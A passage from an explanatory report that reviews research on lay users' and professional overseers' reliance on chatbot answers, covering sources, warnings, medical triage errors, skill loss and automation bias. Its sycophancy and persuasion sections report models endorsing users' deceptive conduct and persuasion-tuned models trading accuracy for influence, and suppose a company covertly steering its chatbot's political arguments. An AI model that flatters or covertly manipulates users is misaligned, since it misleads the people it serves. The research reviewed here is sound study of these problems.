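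| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between the second and fourth rows. In that comparison, adding sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 percentage points and slightly increased acceptance of right ones.

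The best design depends on how accurate the chatbot is. When it is right half the time, people do better with sources alone. Above about 57% accuracy, they do better with sources and an explanation, because the explanation persuades them to keep right answers they would otherwise reject. The calculation assumes that people would treat a better chatbot's answers the same way. That is uncertain, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, and participants found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones. Even so, an experiment with a chatbot that is wrong half the time can easily favour a design that would be second best in ordinary use.

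Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no links. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so these gaps may overstate the benefit of opening a source. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and lower-quality ones would probably help less. Ding and colleagues found that even irrelevant links can increase trust.

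Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves this way. People accepted the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

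Software that pointed out contradictions might help more people notice them, but it wouldn't help with wrong answers that are consistent. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so we can't tell from the experiment how many right answers people would reject if such software flagged a harmless slip. The other explanations were also about different questions, which may account for some of the difference.

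### General warnings

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every answer, so it can't show people which answers to doubt. At best, it could lower trust overall or remind people to check.

In *AI talking science* (2026), Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues describe two experiments on such notices and on trust in chatbots generally. In October 2023, 508 adults in Germany read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Those who saw it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance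 as meaningful.

The warning may have had no effect because people didn't take it in. More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had been told about the chatbot's sources, although excluding those participants did not change the result. Everything the chatbot wrote about sunscreen was also correct, so a warning that lowered its credibility would have led people to trust it too little. The experiment shows that this kind of notice is easy to ignore, but it didn't test whether the notice would help someone catch an error.

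In the second experiment, in February 2024, 1,059 people read the same information from either the chatbot or a human scientist. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, against 5.11) and the information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). People therefore adjusted their trust according to the apparent source, even though the warning had barely affected it.

More specific warnings can lower trust without changing what people conclude. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to take the user's side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. When the banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", people trusted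 it a little less and were less inclined to use it again. But they were about as convinced that they had been right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

Trust and reliance clearly differed here. The evidence that the warnings had no influence on people's conclusions is weaker than the title suggests, because the experiment could not rule out a small benefit. The 95% intervals for the two stronger warnings' effects on people's belief that they were in the right included effects larger than the smallest one the researchers had planned to detect. Users also cannot look up the answer to a quarrel with a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether warnings about factual errors have the same weakness, but did not test this.

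### Practice and lessons

One way to train users is to have them look for a chatbot's faults, so that they learn where it fails, but this may also make them trust it more. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 Americans held 551 conversations with a chatbot and flagged any response that seemed problematic, questionable or unfair. Many didn't find the problems they had expected, and on average participants considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any problems.

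Some increase in trust is reasonable, since a chatbot that does well when people look for its faults is probably better than one that doesn't. But a few conversations are a weak test. Suppose someone asks five questions and recognises half of the errors they see. They have a 77% chance of finding no errors if the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and still a 44% chance if it is wrong 30% of the time. The people who trusted the chatbot most at the start were also the least likely to flag anything, so they may have learned the least from the exercise.

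Lay users also tend to test chatbots for the wrong things. University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that participants often tried obvious tests, such as asking for instructions for something illegal, and could miss subtler problems such as social bias. A chatbot's refusal to give such instructions doesn't show that its answers to everyday questions, such as how long rice keeps, are accurate. People would probably learn more by asking about subjects they know well, where they can recognise mistakes, although the results might not apply to other subjects.

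Lessons about AI have not always helped either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, who found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. This may be because a lesson can teach people that chatbots make things up, which most users in Ryser and colleagues' survey already knew, without teaching them to recognise an invented fact. Capital Medical University's trial will test a more practical lesson on using chatbots for medical questions.

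### Answering first, and letting the chatbot decline

Another approach slows people down by having them answer before they see the chatbot's answer. If the two differ, the user has a reason to look again. This could help someone who has a rough idea of the answer, but someone who has no idea how long rice keeps, for example, gains little from comparing the chatbot's answer with a guess.

People can become more overconfident after seeing a language model's answers, even when their accuracy improves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants answered questions, then saw a language model's answers and answered again. In the group that also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but people's average confidence rose from 69% to 85%. They were overconfident by about 6 percentage points before they saw the model's answers and by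 about 15 afterwards. Because everyone answered first, we can't tell from these figures whether doing so made people more careful, but it didn't prevent them from becoming too sure of their second answers.

A chatbot could also withhold its doubtful answers. Models already differ greatly in how often they do this, as their hallucination rates show. Withholding spares users from having to spot those errors, but it has the same drawback as rejecting every flagged answer. In the invented example above, a chatbot that withheld the 200 flagged answers would give 765 right answers and 35 wrong ones. Its users would find another 120 right answers by searching, for a total of 885, 15 fewer than if they had seen and accepted every answer.

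Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on what happens in the other 80 searches. People hold 35 false beliefs instead of 100 if they end those searches aware that they don't know the answer, but 115 if they settle on something false that they found online. Declining to answer therefore works best when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, and when the chatbot can refer people to a better source, such as a pharmacist or a food safety agency.

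A chatbot can also leave out only the doubtful parts of an answer. Warren and colleagues cite research in which removing false information from answers increased people's trust. The extra trust may be justified if the remaining text is more accurate. But readers can't see what was removed, so they don't learn that part of the original answer was doubtful.

### Why developers may hesitate

Visible doubt can make a product less attractive. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people's willingness to use the system averaged 2.91 out of 5 when it wrote "I'm not sure" and 3.25 when it expressed no doubt. One participant found it "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". Ibrahim and colleagues' specific warnings also made people less likely to want to return. Spatharioti and colleagues' highlights had no statistically significant effect on satisfaction, though the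 average rating was 3.7 out of 5 with both highlight colours and 4.2 with no highlights.

In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends phrases like "I'm not sure", but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users. A company that follows this advice may still worry about losing users to a rival whose chatbot sounds certain. Users notice expressions of doubt, but often never learn about the errors these helped them avoid.

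When Warren and colleagues told people whether the chatbot had been right, trust fell further on average after a wrong answer if the chatbot had sounded sure. One person they interviewed said they would probably stop using AI after a confident mistake. The researchers therefore suggest that developers should lean towards caution. The loss of trust is likely to be smaller in ordinary use, where nobody tells people which answers were wrong.

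Developers have less reason to resist adding sources. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, people rated how well correct answers without an explanation were justified at 4.45 out of 7 when the answers included links and 2.58 when they didn't. With links, people were also more confident in their own final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Links can please users and help them catch errors, but that satisfaction may be why so few people open them.

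## When does everyday reliance become a safety concern?

Most of the errors that people accept from chatbots, such as a wrong release date for a film, do little harm. But someone having a severe asthma attack could die after accepting a chatbot's advice that seeing a doctor can wait until tomorrow. Both errors lower an accuracy score by the same amount, and a lay user may be no better at spotting the dangerous one.

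An error rate therefore can't show by itself when reliance becomes a safety concern, in the sense of a problem that developers, health services or governments should act on instead of leaving it to each user. Five conditions seem to matter:

- The harm is serious or hard to undo.
- The user can't spot the error and doesn't check.
- Many people receive the same error.
- Reliance weakens people's ability to judge without the tool.
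- Something other than the user's interest shapes the answer.

Hidden or widely shared errors are a safety concern mainly when the harm is also serious. A popular chatbot could give thousands of people the wrong date for a film, and few would notice or look it up, but it would hardly matter. Weaker judgement and distorted answers, however, can do damage even if no single answer is badly wrong.

### How an average can hide missed emergencies

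OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its ability to triage, or decide how urgently someone needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. For each of these 60 vignettes they varied the patient's race and sex, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether the patient mentioned a misleading opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. That made 16 variants of each vignette and 960 responses. Three doctors had decided in advance how urgent each case was. For half of the vignettes they settled on a single right answer:

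| Right advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

In the emergencies, 33 of the 64 responses (52%) advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Doctors call this under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs.

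For the other half of the vignettes, the doctors accepted two neighbouring answers, and 96% of the responses were within that range. Across both halves, about 81% of the 960 responses were acceptable. That figure is almost no guide to how ChatGPT Health handled emergencies, because they made up only 64 of the responses. It would have scored 78% overall if it had got all of them wrong, and 85% if it had got them all right. Emergencies are probably a much smaller share of the questions people ask on an ordinary day, so mistakes in them would affect an average over everyday use even less.

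Average accuracy can also improve while triage of emergencies does not. On vignettes with a single right answer, adding test results raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely because fewer healthy people were advised to see a doctor. Under-triage of emergencies was 47% without test results and 56% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a developer who tracked only average accuracy would have seen a big improvement.

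The 52% under-triage rate comes from two conditions: an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged in a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies. Including those responses would lower the rate to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. They conclude that the system recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to develop.

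Patients would find this kind of error very hard to catch. In one response about asthma, ChatGPT Health described a raised carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" and then explained why it didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. This looks like careful medical reasoning and includes the correct warning sign. Patients would also need to check the advice before it caused harm, unlike a film date, which anyone can look up a week later. A person who is struggling to breathe may not have an hour to compare websites.

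Another failure, just as hard to predict, involved a banner linking to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results, although the patient was in the same danger. A user who had seen the banner work once would have no reason to expect it to fail.

### Is the 52% an effect of the test?

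OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design of the ChatGPT Health study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health works through conversation, so patients can answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued the opposite, that tidy descriptions written by doctors should have made the task easier because real patients leave out symptoms, as Bean and colleagues found. Both arguments are plausible. Follow-up questions can recover some of what patients leave out, but under the test's instructions the chatbot had to choose one of four letters without asking any.

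Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much those instructions mattered. They ran the original vignettes on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. For the four emergency vignettes, under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
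|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The researchers had two language models convert each free-text answer to the rewritten cases into a letter for an urgency category. Every answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. This answer was put in the "within 24–48 hours" category because its main recommendation was same-day care. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe.

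Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a model may give different advice in different formats, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the scoring. In their own test of an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer and in all 25 when it could write freely. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) found that multiple choice helped some models and hurt others.

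Some failures remained after the format changed. When the asthma patient gave only symptoms, the newer models mostly advised less than emergency care in every format, and ChatGPT Health had done so in 15 of 16 responses. Either the models are wrong about this patient or the emergency label is too strict. The three doctors behind the original test considered the case an emergency that no experienced clinician would delay treating, but the doctor who reviewed the replication disagreed.

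A more recent test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots answered in prose, and lung specialists graded the answers. On the 50 most urgent questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Over all 150 questions, the rates were 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3%, so the average again understated the error rate where mistakes were most dangerous. A similar benchmark, *Large language models for late-life depression*, found under-triage rates of 10% to 22%, and complete crisis advice in at most 40% of the 30 cases that needed it.

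Chatbots therefore miss emergencies even when they can answer in their own words, but 52% is a poor estimate of how often. The failures don't seem inevitable. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool made for doctors leaned towards caution. Nobody in these tests was really ill, and none of the chatbots received an answer to a follow-up question.

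### When many people get the same answer

Suppose three friends each look up the same fact in a different place, and each source is right 90% of the time. If the sources make mistakes independently, at least two of the friends will be right 97% of the time. If all three ask the same chatbot and get the same answer, they will all be wrong 10% of the time. Each friend is as likely to be right as before, but when the answer is wrong, nobody in the group has a reason to question it.

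The asthma vignette may be an example. If the original doctors were right, six models from three companies all tended to make the same mistake, and a patient who asked a second chatbot would probably have got the same advice. Similarly, NewsGuard found that six of 11 chatbots repeated the same false story about Chinese cargo planes.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how much chatbots' answers vary. They gave 27 language models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. Software split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million single claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. For comparison, the researchers did the same with up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic.

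They calculated diversity with a formula that ecologists use for species. If *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*, then

diversity = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Diversity here is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. Four claims that each appear 25% of the time have a diversity of 4. If one claim appears 70% of the time and the other three appear 10% each, the diversity is only about 2.6, because most readers will see the same claim.

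Search results scored 3,110 for diversity on average, 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger, because the method scored search conservatively. Models were more diverse when they retrieved web pages before answering, and smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. Newer models were also generally more diverse than older ones, contrary to the common fear that AI is steadily narrowing what people read.

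More varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Forty web pages can add false claims as well as true ones, and a model that gave everyone the same correct answer would score badly on variety. Individuals don't read all 40 pages, so the concern is what people see as a group. If a chatbot tells everyone in Britain that cooked rice keeps for three to four days, few of them will learn that their own food agency advises 24 hours. With a search engine, some people would open the agency's page and might tell others.

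A developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once, while a false claim copied across hundreds of websites may stay there for years. But somebody has to notice the error first, and that takes longer when the other sources people consult contain the same error.

### Losing the ability to judge without help

People who let an AI assistant compare sources for them may get worse at doing it themselves, or never learn how. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) tested a related idea in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants learned about a subject from either AI summaries or web links, then wrote advice for a friend.

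*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used ChatGPT or Google to learn about planting a vegetable garden. In the second, 1,979 people got the same information, either as a summary or as linked pages. In the third, everyone used Google, but some saw its AI Overview and others saw ordinary links. Across these experiments, people who read AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning less. The advice they wrote was shorter and more alike. Other people, who didn't know which tool the writers had used, found that advice less helpful and were less inclined to follow it.

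Adding links to the summaries did not solve the problem. Melumad explains in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that once participants had a summary, they weren't motivated to open the sources.

These results seem to conflict with the political experiments, in which chatbot users learned about as much as search users. But Luettgau and colleagues asked people to rate statements as true or false, which is easier than explaining a subject in their own words. Melumad and Yun's participants were also writing to an imaginary friend, and their pay didn't depend on quality, so the AI group may have known more than they wrote. Shallow knowledge is often enough, too, and Melumad recommends using AI for quick factual questions.

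Two studies by another team looked at the ability to judge what is true. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues asked 80 people to tell real news items from fake ones. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% after people discussed the items with an AI system, but returned to 60% on new items without it. In the team's *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), AI help improved accuracy by 21%, but people's unaided performance on new items fell by 15.3% over time. Both studies suggest that AI help fails to teach this skill, but only the second suggests that it damages the skill.

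The largest recent experiments on unaided performance involve school skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had 1,222 people work on fractions or reading comprehension for about 15 minutes. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, set up to give the right answer immediately. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

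| Last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI earlier | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could solve three by asking GPT-5. In the second experiment, they excluded people using a test taken before anyone had AI help, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

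In that second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, nearly the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well at the start.

The people without AI had also just practised on every earlier problem, while many in the AI group had practised very little. The results may therefore reflect missed practice more than the loss of an ability people already had. Participants had nothing to gain from solving more problems. The researchers also tested them only minutes after taking the AI away, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

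*Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses one of these weaknesses by randomly assigning people to different ways of using AI. Participants wrote an essay on a question such as whether to ban private cars from city centres. One group had to copy the AI's text with minimal changes. Another had to write down a position and an outline before the AI became available, then compare these with the AI's response. A third group had no AI. All three groups wrote another essay without help 15 to 20 minutes later.

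On a seven-point scale, raters scored the copying group's reasoning 0.38 points lower than that of the group without AI. The group that had drafted first did not score lower than the group without AI. The researchers describe the copying condition as a deliberate extreme and don't claim that anyone permanently lost a skill. The people who drafted first also did more work of several kinds, so it isn't clear which part of that work protected them.

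*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse afterwards, and those who put more independent effort into the puzzles improved more. Predictions based on people's scores with AI also overestimated how well they would do without it, and a teacher, an employer or the person themselves could make the same mistake.

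The case for concern is strongest for people still learning something they will later have to do alone, and weaker for an adult who asks a chatbot about leftovers. None of these experiments measured whether years of asking chatbots make people worse at noticing wrong answers, the question that matters most for lay users in general.

### Answers shaped by other interests

Most of the errors discussed so far happen even though everyone involved wants the answer to be right. A chatbot can also mislead users because its training or instructions favor something other than accuracy, such as winning users' approval or changing their opinions.

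Sycophancy can make everyday reliance on AI assistants a safety concern. In the 2025 paper "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence", Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

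The last result is why sycophancy may be hard to get rid of. Users normally leave a bad product, but here they preferred the version that served them worse. The word "dependence" in the title overstates the evidence, since Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to return after a short experiment, not whether people came to depend on the chatbot. The effect of sycophancy may also vary by subject, because Luettgau and colleagues' instructions to be sycophantic made no detectable difference to political beliefs. A user can easily find other views on a political question, but in a private quarrel the chatbot may be the only adviser, and it has only the user's account.

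Deliberate persuasion is a more obvious worry. "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, December 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive models worked largely by packing their replies with information. This combination is risky for lay users, who tend to find long, detailed answers more convincing and have little chance of checking every claim.

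People in such experiments discuss one political issue with a model that is trying to change their mind. A chatbot that could change people's minds unnoticed during ordinary use would be more alarming. For example, a company could, without telling users, instruct its chatbot to argue for one side of an economic policy whenever the topic came up.

Such a chatbot might have few chances to persuade people, since most probably seldom ask one about economic policy. The danger seems greater for a voter who turns to a chatbot to learn about a policy and mistakes a one-sided argument for neutral information. Even a small shift in opinion could matter in a close referendum if a company used its chatbot to influence all its users, although changing someone's opinion of a policy does not necessarily change their vote.

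### What people would do without a chatbot

A chatbot's error rate doesn't show whether its users would be better off without it, because that depends on what they would do instead. Some would phone a nurse or find a good website, while others would search badly, ask a friend who knows no more than they do, or wait and hope the problem goes away.

Many people ask chatbots about their health when professional help is hard to reach. In a January 2026 report on how people use ChatGPT for health, OpenAI said that about 70% of these conversations take place outside clinic hours, and that about 580,000 messages a week come from places more than 30 minutes from a hospital. For someone who can't easily reach a professional, a chatbot that is right most of the time may well be the best adviser available, and advice to avoid chatbots because they sometimes miss emergencies could make things worse.

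The usual alternatives also miss emergencies. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* examined 64 cases that had led to an official report because triage or medical guidance had gone wrong, which shows that patients can receive dangerous advice without using a chatbot. When testers entered these cases into a symptom checker, an automated questionnaire that recommends a level of care, its advice was rated safe 94% of the time. This doesn't show that the software is better than the people who gave the original advice, because the researchers included only cases where that advice had failed, and almost any second attempt would look good by comparison.

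Rejecting good advice is also dangerous. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* describes a study in which 53% of the people a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or not needed to go. But if even a modest share were in danger, ignoring correct advice could do more harm than following wrong advice. None of the studies in the review reported a serious injury or death caused by an AI triage tool, though they were too few and too small to rule out rare cases.

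Too much caution can also cause harm. ChatGPT Health recommended further action, usually making an appointment, to 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. If millions of people followed such advice, those who needed a doctor would wait longer.

A worked example can bring these points together. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. Suppose that each asks one question and that one question in 1,000 describes an emergency. (This share is invented.) That makes 40,000 emergencies a day. The number of people who wrongly wait because they accept a wrong answer is then

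questions × error rate × acceptance rate

The table takes its error rates from two results from Xiao and colleagues and the 52% for ChatGPT Health. The 60% acceptance rate for wrong advice comes from a study in the same review, in which 60% of people whom a tool had told to get more urgent care than they needed intended to follow the advice. This is a rough stand-in, because no comparable figure was available for people told to wait. The table also assumes that 20% of people correctly told to go to hospital stay at home anyway, which is another invented figure.

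| Per day, out of 40,000 emergencies | 8% error rate | 22% error rate | 52% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly told to wait | 3,200 | 8,800 | 20,800 |
| Accept that advice and wait | 1,920 | 5,280 | 12,480 |
| Rightly told to go, but stay at home | 7,360 | 6,240 | 3,840 |
| Total who wait | 9,280 | 11,520 | 16,320 |
| Share who wait | 23% | 29% | 41% |

Even with the lowest error rate, nearly 2,000 people a day accept a dangerous mistake. Whether the chatbot still helps overall depends on how many of the same people would have stayed at home without it. If 30% (12,000) would have stayed, the chatbot gets 2,720 more people to hospital every day. If only 20% (8,000) would have stayed, it keeps 1,280 more people at home. The break-even point is about 23% for the most accurate of the three and 41% for the least.

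The chatbot tests don't provide this comparison figure. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, chatbot users and people using their normal sources were about equally good at choosing what to do, which suggests the average difference may be small. But those participants could take their time, and all lived in a country with a good public health website.

The example also shows why making everyone more suspicious is risky. Suppose a warning makes people ten percentage points less likely to follow the chatbot's advice, whether it is right or wrong. With the 52% error rate, 160 fewer people a day would wait. With the 8% error rate, 3,360 more people a day would wait, because most of the advice they ignored would have been correct.

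These totals mix people with very different alternatives. A chatbot that misses 8% of emergencies may be a dangerous replacement for a call to an experienced nurse, but it could lead someone with nobody to call to go to hospital instead of back to bed.

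## What does this mean for people who are supposed to oversee AI systems?

When an AI system's mistakes could do serious harm, the usual safeguard is a person who checks its output. A caseworker reviews a benefits decision recommended by software, or a doctor considers a suggested diagnosis. A rater picks the better of two chatbot answers, and the developer uses the choice to train the model. Like lay users, these people often judge answers they could not have produced themselves, at least not in the time they have.

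People who oversee AI systems are only partly comparable to lay users. A doctor can examine the patient, order a test and read records the model has never seen, so a doctor who rejects the model's answer is more likely than a lay user to find the right one. Professionals also have legal duties towards the people they decide about, and they keep records in which someone can later find a mistake. The time they have varies. A specialist may spend an hour on a hard case, but the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes its professor Ben Green as saying that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review. Raters are probably closest to lay users, since many have only the text of the answer and a few minutes to judge it.

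### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Much of the early research was on pilots. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse of automation, relying on it too much, from disuse, neglecting it when it would help. The paper lists workload and the automation's reliability among the things that affect how well people monitor it.

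A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), covered aviation, medicine and the military. It explained automation bias mainly by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks will look least often at the one that rarely goes wrong, which is sensible while it works but makes a failure easier to miss.

Experience offers some protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong, and that of the most experienced fell from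 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers set the error rate themselves and used the first ten suggestions to build trust, so these figures don't show how often radiologists go wrong with a real product.

Doctors also follow bad advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

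The gap between the two groups is hard to interpret because the trial had no group without AI. Only one group could get correct help on three of the cases, so a doctor in the other group who recognised and ignored every planted error might still have scored lower than a colleague who had received the right answer.

Warnings about particular cases may help overseers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them with planted errors. Some doctors also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit might be smaller with naturally occurring errors, because different models often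 make the same mistakes.

Citations can mislead doctors too, even when they read them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors who work in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

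In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors who saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who saw some support did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Still, these doctors were specialists who had just read the evidence, whereas most lay users never open a link.

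Other experiments have found less automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 observations. The model was wrong 120 times, and pathologists made an error by adopting its answer 12 times. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while right advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results.

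Overseers can also work hard and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but not in ways that would have exposed the hidden defects. Their confidence was about the same on tasks where the group caught few defects as on tasks where it caught many.

### Worse together than the better one alone

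An organisation that adds a human reviewer to an AI system usually expects the two together to do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary). If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

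People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Two tasks from a single study show how this can go either way:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

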